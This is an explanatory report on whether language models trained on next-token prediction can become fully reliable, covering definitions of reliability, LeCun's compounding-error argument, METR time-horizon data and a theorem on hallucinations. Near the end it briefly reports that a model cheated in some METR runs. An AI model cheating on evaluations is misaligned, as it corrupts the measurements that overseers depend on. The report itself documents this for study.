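# Can language models trained on next-token prediction become fully reliable, and do they already make fewer errors than inexperienced people?

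## Next-token prediction and four meanings of reliable

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses those probabilities to write. Language models power the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for facts, calculations, computer code and advice. Their training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece, or token, that actually comes next.

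This report is about two claims. The first is that a system first trained to predict text can never become fully reliable. The second is that language models already make fewer errors than inexperienced people, meaning people without training or regular practice in the task. Much of the dispute over both claims is about what "reliable" means, and some of it is about what "trained on next-token prediction" means.

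### How a model learns and writes

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. For example, a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

For training, developers split text into pairs, each made of an input and the token that follows it. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, the blogger Boris the Brave (2026) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat", where "The" is paired with the correct next token "cat", "The cat" with "sat", and so on. For each input, the model outputs a probability for every token it could write next, and the training procedure slightly raises the probability of the correct one. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount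 of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

Unlike training, writing provides no correct next token to compare the model's prediction with. Suppose someone gives the trained model the words "The cat sat". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Likely next tokens | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sat | on 60%, down 20%, by 5% | on |
| The cat sat on | the 80%, my 8%, a 5% | the |
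| The cat sat on the | mat 30%, floor 20%, sofa 15% | mat |
| The cat sat on the mat | full stop 70%, and 10% | full stop |

The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to predict the next one. This is called autoregressive generation. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

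The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at these steps. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes it as p(x₁, …, x_K) = ∏ p(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1}), where x_k is the token in position k and the bar means "given". In the table, the continuation "on the mat." has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 10%. Training adjusts the model's settings to make the texts in the training data as probable as possible under this formula.

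### Base models and post-training

A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues any text it is given, even a question. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small and old base model. It continued with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. A larger base model can do the same. When Lambert gives the much larger base version of Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model, Tülu 3, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

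Post-training is the later training that changes how the base model responds. In the classic recipe that Lambert describes, developers first train the base model on prompts paired with good responses. They then collect comparisons in which a person, or nowadays often another AI model, picks the better of two responses. A second model learns to predict those picks, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, developers can reward the model more directly, by having a program check the final answer or run tests. Both methods score the whole response rather than each token.

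Post-training can have a large effect. In a 2022 study described in lecture slides from UT Austin, human raters preferred InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to GPT-3, which had 175 billion and only next-token training. The study measured helpfulness on one set of prompts, not general capability. Developers have since used post-training for more purposes. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes using reinforcement learning to train its models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. According to PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), models also learn to use tools such as a browser during post-training.

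### The objective, the form of output and the finished system

"Trained on next-token prediction" can refer to the first training objective, to the one-token-at-a-time form of the output, or to the finished system, which has also had training on checked results and may use tools. People who disagree about the phrase are often using different meanings. Piper holds that chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replied beneath her article that they are exactly that at every stage of production, because later training only shifts the probabilities and almost all the information is in the base model. The reader is right about the form of the output, at least for ordinary chatbots (a few language models, called diffusion models, do not write in sequence). But Piper is right about the objective, because reinforcement learning rewards a response for being good or correct rather than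 for matching the text of the internet.

The distinction matters because a limit on one of the three need not limit the others. For example, writing one token at a time does not in principle limit what a model can write. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that for any distribution of texts, including those of an expert who never errs, some next-token predictor can reproduce it by following the product formula above. Whether training ever finds such a predictor remains open. Small chances of error may also compound over a long text. Even then, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, the model might be nearly perfect at each step, and an outside program that detects errors and backtracks could still reach the right answer.

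"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" attributes failures in its own experiment to the training objective. The model was given small networks in which several paths lead out from a central point, and it had to write the path from the centre to a named goal. The task is easy when working back from the goal. During next-token training, however, the input includes the correct path so far, so for every step after the first the model only needs to look up which point comes next. It learns this shortcut and never learns the first step, which is the only one that requires choosing between paths. Two quite different architectures, the Transformer and Mamba, both failed. A checking program can't fix this, because the model never learned to plan the path, but training the model to predict several tokens in advance solved the problem in some settings.

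Letter counting shows a finished system getting past an earlier weakness. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also writes one token at a time, but it spells the word out letter by letter and reaches the correct answer, 1. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical analysis that identifies mechanisms by which reinforcement learning improves on next-token training when the training data mixes short and long worked solutions to a single task.

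Later training does not necessarily remove the defects left by the first stage. The usual method of learning from human feedback penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. Lambert leans towards the view that post-training mostly draws out knowledge the base model already has, and he considers it an open question whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. If post-training mostly does that, gaps in the base model's knowledge will tend to persist unless the system can look things up. Anyone who argues from the training objective to the finished system has to show that the particular defect survives the stages in between.

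The training objective does not describe what happens inside the model. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares confusing the two to saying that people doing arithmetic are really trying to reproduce, because evolution selected their brains for reproduction. The comparison is a reason to reject the argument that models must be unreliable because they are trained to predict the next token, but it is not evidence of how often they make errors.

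### Errors, abstentions and confidence

For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes right answers, errors and abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer, such as "I don't know". The error rate is the number of errors divided by the total number of questions, abstentions included.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact, so a spelling mistake is an error but not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

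Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right. A well-calibrated source can still be wrong often. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

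### Four senses of full reliability

With these terms in place, "fully reliable" can mean any of the following:

1. Right on every question.
2. Never asserting a falsehood, with abstention allowed.
3. An error rate below a stated bound on a stated kind of task.
4. Dependable once its answers have passed through a check.

Whether a source is reliable in sense 1 depends heavily on which questions are in the set. OpenAI notes that some real-world questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or ability to search, so no source, human or machine, can be reliable in sense 1 on a set that contains one.

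A model that responds "I don't know" to everything is useless, but it satisfies sense 2 because it never asserts a falsehood. Anyone who claims reliability in this sense should therefore also report the share of questions the model answers. But abstaining is not always a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and abstains or passes the case to a person.

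Sense 3 is closest to what engineers mean. In aviation, for example, Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from the US regulator of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, rather than none. According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and the evidence may stop being valid when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. Agents (models that carry out tasks through software) can also have the same average success rate but differ in consistency. Suppose two agents each complete half their tasks. One always succeeds on the same half, so a user can learn which tasks to give it, while the other has an even chance on every task at every attempt. The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, the average of (2p − 1)² where p is the success rate on a task,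 gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.

Sense 4 describes the reliability of the model and an external check together. An external check tests an answer using something other than the model's own first attempt, such as a tool, a source, a proof checker, another model or a person. Having a person as the last step is not enough to make the combination reliable. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it.

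### One example on 1,000 questions

Suppose two systems take the same test of 1,000 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 700 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 290 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Error rate, all questions | 10% | 1% |
| Errors per answer given | 10% | 1.4% |

Neither system answers every question correctly or avoids all falsehoods. A gives more right answers, 900 to B's 700, but B gives fewer false ones, 10 to A's 100. Whether each system's error rate is low enough depends on the stated bound. If the bound is 2% of all questions, B passes and A fails. If it is 15%, both pass, and A's extra 200 right answers become a reason to prefer it. The last row divides errors by answers given instead of questions asked, so B's figure is 10 out of 710.

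Whether A or B ranks higher after a check depends on how good the check is. If it catches every wrong answer and passes every right one, A is better, because it leaves the user with 900 right answers and B leaves 700. If the check misses one wrong answer in ten, A delivers 900 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while B delivers 700 right answers and 1 wrong one. The better choice then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much work checking takes, since A's output needs 290 more checks than B's.

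Real systems show the same split but perform much worse. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. About 76% of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong, compared with about 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone.

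## Whether errors compound as a text gets longer

A language model uses its own earlier output as input, so a mistake near the start of a text can lead to more mistakes later on. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, based the best-known mathematical argument against language models on this fact. He assumes that each token has the same probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, that errors are independent, and that no later token can repair one. A text of n tokens is then fully correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any e above zero.

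The half-life is the length at which the text has an even chance of being fully correct. It equals ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e.

| Error rate per token | Half-life | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

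Dividing the error rate by ten multiplies the half-life by ten. On this formula, better training postpones the failure and never removes it.

### Where LeCun made the argument

Sources disagree about the origin of LeCun's argument that errors compound exponentially. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* as the most-cited version, but quotes no passage from it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a LinkedIn post from May 2023. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), copies a series of LeCun's posts that contain the argument. The posts link to slides from his opening statement at a 2023 New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. That debate has better support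 as the origin than either the 2022 paper or the LinkedIn post.

In the same posts, LeCun said that training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, can reduce e. But he held that it cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need fluent models that are not autoregressive.

According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself. LeCun still included the formula in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, where he marked independence as an assumption and called the problem unfixable without a major redesign, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

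LeCun also has objections that do not depend on the formula. The Decoder reported a debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind in which LeCun argued that predicting discrete tokens works for language, because a dictionary is finite, but fails for the continuous physical world. In September 2026, in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That claim is about intelligence in general and could be true even if models wrote long texts without a single error.

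### What counts as an error

The algebra is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its premises. The least discussed premise is that one wrong token ruins the whole result. This is nearly true for some outputs, since one wrong digit makes an account number useless and one wrong character can stop a program from running. But an essay with a clumsy word can still be good, and a chain of reasoning with a false intermediate step can still reach the right conclusion if the step is later retracted.

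LeCun's definition of e does not clearly separate final errors from repairable ones. If e is the chance that a token puts every correct answer out of reach, then any error ruins the text, but few tokens are errors in that sense. A model that writes "the total is 12" can usually continue with "no, that is wrong, it is 14". If e is the chance of writing something false or unsuitable, it is much larger, but many of those errors can be repaired. The argument works only if the rate of final errors alone is large enough to matter. Figures such as 1% are illustrations, not measurements of that rate.

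Under the strict definition, the calculation doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the chances of ruin at each step, given that none has happened before, the probability of a correct text is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whatever the dependence between steps. Whether this product goes to zero depends on how the risk per token changes as the text gets longer. If the risk never falls below some fixed floor, the product goes to zero and LeCun's conclusion holds. If the risk falls fast enough, the product stays well above zero. For example, with a risk of 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the text stays correct with a probability of about 98% at any length.

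### Errors at a few decisive tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the risk is concentrated. Most tokens follow easily from grammar and from the text just before them, and they get easier as the context grows. A minority, which the paper calls key tokens, depend on distant context or on knowledge: factual claims, logical operators, references back to something earlier, changes of topic. One of the studies the paper draws on found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. Arbuzov and colleagues replace LeCun's formula with one that has two rates:

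P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate for the rest. In an invented example, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and 910 others with an error rate of 0.001%. The chance that the whole text is correct is about 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

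In longer texts, the chance of a correct text depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length n. If the text has 10,000 tokens and 900 of them are key, the chance drops to about 0.01%. If k stops growing at 90 because the important decisions have all been made, the chance is still about 37%. The paper also works out intermediate cases. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance falls as a power of n, and if k grows with the square root of n, it falls faster than a power but more slowly than an exponential.

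The evidence that k grows slowly is weak. If k is a stable share of about 9%, it grows in proportion to length, which still gives exponential decay, with a longer half-life. Arbuzov and colleagues cite the small, stable share as support for their model, but they also assume that k grows more slowly than n, which is hard to reconcile with a stable share. Their main evidence that k can stop growing is a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with less than 1.5% loss of accuracy. This shows that a model needs to keep little of what it has read, but not that a long answer contains few chances to go wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

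In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that reliability remains difficult to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. They re-examine studies in which accuracy falls steeply on longer tasks and find that the decline tracks other variables, such as the number of facts to combine or the size of the problem, rather than the number of tokens. This is a fair correction to the formula, but it is less reassuring to users because longer assignments usually have more facts to combine.

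### Dependence between errors

At the same average error rate, a text can be more likely to be flawless when errors depend on each other. If 100 texts of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total, the average error rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, about 37 of the texts are flawless. If all 100 errors come from misunderstandings in ten of the texts, the other 90 are flawless. Arbuzov and colleagues expect errors to cluster this way because a wrong decision at a key token leads the model to continue fluently and consistently in the wrong direction.

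The paper also cites the gains from majority voting. In one study, sampling several solutions to a problem and taking the most common final answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. The paper argues that if errors compounded uniformly, more samples would just produce more failures, but this doesn't follow. Suppose compounding errors leave only 30% of solutions correct and scatter the other 70% over dozens of wrong answers. The right answer still wins the vote. Voting works when separate attempts fail in different ways, so its success is weak evidence about how errors depend on each other within one attempt.

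### Recovery

Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at each step. Suppose the chance of leaving the track is 0.01 and the chance of getting back is 0.2. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If s is the share of steps on track, then 0.01 × s = 0.2 × (1 − s), which gives s = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. Each departure lasts five steps on average, and by step 1,000 the chance of being on track has levelled off at about 95%. Without recovery, that chance would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

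Even weak recovery makes a large difference. If the chance of returning is 0.01 per step, the long-run share is 50%, and at 0.001 it is still 9%.

However, the 95% is the chance that a text is on track at a given step. The chance that it never leaves the track is still 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. Which number matters depends on the use. If a model reasons at length and the user needs only the final answer, the chance of being on track at the end matters. If every line goes into a contract or a patient's record, or a step can't be undone, such as sending an email, the chance of a flawless text is closer to what the user needs.

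Miranda offers the chain as a hypothesis to test against the simple formula in systems with a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the formal language Lean, and reports no results yet. But models do recover from some errors. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, someone whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that a model writing out its reasoning can give a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. In such cases the probability of error rises and then falls, so it does not only accumulate.

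Another commenter replied that this leaves a deeper problem. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of human text, then as its text gets longer, it becomes exponentially less likely to be something a human would write, compared with human text of the same length. The model then has to continue from input unlike anything in its training data. The commenter gave the example of a chess game in which GPT-4 played legal moves for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal ones.

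The mathematics in the reply is sound, but improbable text isn't necessarily false. A writer who uses "perhaps" slightly more often than everyone else also produces books that drift exponentially far from the average book, without making any errors. The post's author similarly answered that what matters is whether each continuation makes sense given what came before. In the chess game, however, drift did lead to errors, so the objection holds for some tasks, and how much it matters has to be measured.

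A defender of LeCun's argument quoted in the post thought the remedy was a huge collection of models' mistakes followed by corrections, and that nobody would ever assemble one. Reinforcement learning has since supplied part of such a collection. It rewards a model for correct final answers, and the model learns from its own attempts, including the mistakes in them. OpenAI reports that its models learn to recognise mistakes this way. A model that only imitates human text gets much less practice at recognising mistakes.

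### Failing to learn the right predictor

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that LeCun's argument tacitly assumes that training has succeeded, so that the model is nearly right at each step and goes wrong only because small errors add up during generation. But a model may fail to learn the right predictor at all, in which case it goes wrong immediately, even on a short text.

The paper's path-finding task isolates this failure. Models were meant to plan a route from the centre to the goal, but they learned to look up the next point instead. The paper calls this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the shortcut works, the model can learn to plan only from the first point, which is hard to learn from. Finding it requires a chain of several look-ups back from the goal, and the training signal does not distinguish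 a chain with one wrong link from a chain with every link wrong. In the worst case, the search for the right chain takes exponentially long.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models on 200,000 examples until the models fitted them perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, the models found the right path about one time in d, where d is the number of paths, the same rate as random guessing. To confirm the cause, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first step. The models then followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Even small models learned the task when trained to write the route backwards, from the goal to the centre, because each point has only one possible predecessor.

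A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), reports that the failure appeared even with only two paths to choose from, and that Bachmann and Nagarajan's proposed remedy, training the model to predict several tokens at once, did not work consistently. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure happens in story-writing, where an author must settle the backstory before writing the conflict it explains. The models in the experiment were small, learned a single artificial task, and had to answer without writing any reasoning first. A model that can write out the route backwards before answering can get around the problem.

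The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than LeCun's. Next-token training can miss a solution that is easy to learn in another form, and when it does, lowering the error rate per token or shortening the text will not help.

### A proof about long-range structure

A theoretical result from December 2025 supports the opposite conclusion. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask whether a model that predicts one token well also produces the next k tokens well. They consider a test, called a distinguisher, that takes a passage and the k tokens that follow it and classifies those tokens as coming from the training distribution or from the model. The test might check for a grammatical mistake or a wrong step in a calculation. They prove that minimising next-token loss, the usual measure of prediction error, yields a model whose output no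 test up to a given size can distinguish from the training text by more than a small margin ε.

The proof uses any test that can identify the model's output to improve the model. Making the passages that the test flags less probable lowers the next-token loss by a calculable amount. So if a slightly larger model can't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no such test exists. The training procedure in the theorem doesn't require knowledge of the tests. It only compares the losses of models of increasing size, and with a probability of at least 0.9 it needs to try only two sizes. The size of the model grows as a polynomial in k and does not depend on the length of the whole document.

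This undermines the idea that training on single tokens can teach nothing about longer stretches, but it does not settle how reliable language models can become. The theorem is about recurrent neural networks, an older design than the Transformers behind most chatbots, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did not learn the predictor that works on new networks, so the two results are compatible. The bound on the number of computing steps also grows faster than exponentially with k.

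Each test in the definition starts from a passage of real training text and examines the model's next k tokens. The result therefore covers errors that build up within those k tokens, but it does not directly cover a model that has been continuing from its own output for much longer. The tests also measure resemblance to the training text, not truth. If the training text consists of correct calculations that a small network can check, the model will produce correct calculations too, up to the margin ε. But if the text repeats a common misconception, a model that passes every test will repeat it as often as people do.

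Cao and Vempala also give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...", a sentence that is easy to produce in one order and hard in another. A program can write such sentences by choosing two primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, and it will fail when the number is large enough.

### Accumulated drift

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026), Majumdar tries to identify which tasks suffer most from compounding errors. Majumdar counts an output as acceptable while its distance from a reference answer stays within a tolerance. For code, the distance might be the number of failed tests. For prose, it might be the difference in meaning, so a paraphrase would add no distance. Drift is the part of the tolerance that earlier errors have used up. The more a text has drifted, the smaller the next error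 needs to be to push it over the limit.

Majumdar shows that the chance of an acceptable text of L tokens is at most γ × e^(−εL), where ε is the minimum chance, at each token, of an error large enough to make the text unacceptable by itself. The factor γ is at most 1 and shrinks as drift accumulates, so drift can only lower this limit. If ε is 0.1% and drift has no effect, a text of 1,000 tokens has at most a 37% chance of being acceptable, the same as in LeCun's formula.

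Majumdar's pessimistic conclusion follows from two disputed assumptions. The first is that adding more tokens never brings a text closer to the reference, so a later token cannot undo an error. A model that corrects itself halfway through an answer violates this assumption. The second is that the risk never falls below ε. In his account, only a verifier can repair errors, by inspecting the text as it grows and replacing a faulty part, which resets the drift to zero.

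Majumdar also links compounding to the structure of a task. He argues that most tokens in code depend on others nearby, which he calls a banded dependency, so an error stays local and a checker can find it early. In a poem, the dependency is dense because rhyme, tone and theme connect distant lines, so one early error can spoil the whole and no checker can judge a line before the rest exists. The theorem behind this is weaker than the description. It guarantees that γ shrinks no faster than exponentially for banded tasks, but Majumdar himself remarks that the same bound holds for every task, so any advantage for code must come from a smaller constant in the exponent.

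Majumdar illustrates the two patterns by measuring how strongly tokens in different positions predict each other. In code and school mathematics, the dependence forms bands or blocks, while in news summaries and stories it is weak and spread over all positions. The measurements cover stretches of 32 tokens, a sentence or two, which is too short to show much about the plot of a story or the design of a large program. Large programs also have distant dependencies, such as a function that hundreds of other files call.

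### Evidence from long tasks

Experiments on long tasks can test whether success falls as the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by removing the need for planning and knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them at every turn which words to look up, and asked for a running total. A model that succeeds at one turn should in principle be able to continue indefinitely.

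If accuracy per step is constant and a model cannot recover from errors, a small improvement in accuracy lets it complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps at which it has a 50% chance of success, from 69 to 138. In the experiment, however, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of previous turns, the models made more new mistakes, and the number rose with the share of wrong totals.

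This dependence is harmful because it makes recovery from an error less likely, although it does not change the chance of a flawless run, which the first error has already ruled out. Larger models that do not reason before answering still showed the effect. Models that reason at length before each answer did not, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Because these reasoning models also write one token at a time, the harmful dependence is not an unavoidable result of writing that way.

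Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tested LeCun's formula on more varied work. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided. METR gives agents software and research tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task takes a person, just as LeCun's formula assumes a constant chance of error for each token. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this happens because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task.

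For each model, METR reports a 50% horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and an 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then 0.32 × h, and the 99% horizon is h/69. An agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

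Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the ratio that a constant failure rate predicts. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was about 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. Its success rate fell much sooner on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and more slowly on long ones.

The mismatch is evidence against a single constant failure rate for all of METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve instead of measuring each separately. The curve is logistic (S-shaped) and relates success to the logarithm of task length. Its slope sets the ratio between the horizons, and a logistic curve never has exactly the shape that a constant failure rate implies. Results on very short and very long tasks also affect the slope, so the 27 minutes partly reflects tasks of quite different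 lengths.

The mismatch also doesn't show that the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose half the tasks suit a model badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half suit it well, with a half-life of 20 hours, and the failure rate is constant within each task. The combined 80% horizon is about 21 minutes and the 50% horizon about 118 minutes, a ratio of 0.18 instead of 0.32, because most early failures come from the tasks with the short half-life. A low ratio could therefore come from a mixture like this, without any recovery from errors, or from agents that often recover once they are well into a task. Separating the two explanations would take records of when each run goes wrong and whether it recovers.

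The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of what Ord's model predicts. Whatever the cause, this makes a long 50% horizon an even poorer guide to reliable work than his formula implies.

The horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a newer set of tasks, estimated a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Under Ord's model, these figures imply that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 18% for GPT-4 to about 0.1% for Opus 4.6. A drop of this size is compatible with LeCun's formula, since he conceded from the start that training can lower e. But because e can change this much, the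 formula is of little use for judging any particular task without the current error rate.

METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the Mythos figure is best read as a lower bound. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes, and METR does not regard the June figures as robust.

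## Whether training on text prediction produces false statements

Errors that build up over a long text cannot explain every false statement, because a model can get a birthday wrong in one short sentence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that next-token training pushes a base model towards false statements even if its training text contains none. They argue that tests that grade answers only as right or wrong then reward guessing. This Nature article revises their 2025 preprint, and three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

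### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues argue that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. To make this precise, they use the language model itself as a classifier. They divide a set of plausible texts into valid and false ones. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half consists of false texts chosen at random.

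For any language model, the theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is false. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong, and |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the classifier's threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

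Suppose there are 1,000 people, and every text states one person's birthday. With 365 possible dates, 1,000 of the possible statements are true and 364,000 are false. Real text mentions everyone equally often, but the model's training text includes the birthdays of only 800 people. The model gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it has no information about the date, so it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, which gives each date 1/365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects the true birthdays of all 200 people.

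| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 10% (a fifth of the valid half of the test) |
| Valid texts divided by false texts | 0.27% |
| δ | 0 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 2 × 10% − 0.27% − 0 = 19.73% |
| Actual error rate | 20% × 364/365 = 19.95% |

The proof treats the two ways of misclassifying a text separately. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model's probability of writing that text is above 1/|E|. That probability is more than twice the text's share of the test, which is 1/(2|E|).

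The model gives each valid text that the classifier rejects a probability of at most the threshold, 1/|E|, so together these texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. But a calibrated model produces texts below the threshold as often as they occur in real text. If those texts make up more than |V|/|E| of the output, the excess must consist of false texts.

### Why next-token training keeps δ small

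The model in the example could avoid all errors by writing only about the 800 people it knows. Then 100% of its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ would be 20% and the lower bound would drop below zero.

Such a model predicts text badly, because a fifth of new text is about the other 200 people and the model gives those statements zero probability. The usual training loss is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x that occurs. This loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text that occurs.

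Kalai and colleagues show that less extreme cases also raise the loss. Suppose the training procedure multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's share above the threshold minus the real share, so its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with a small δ.

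The loss in this derivation is measured on new text from the same source, so a model that merely recited its training examples could avoid errors but would have a high loss. Low δ is also a weak requirement, since a useless model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

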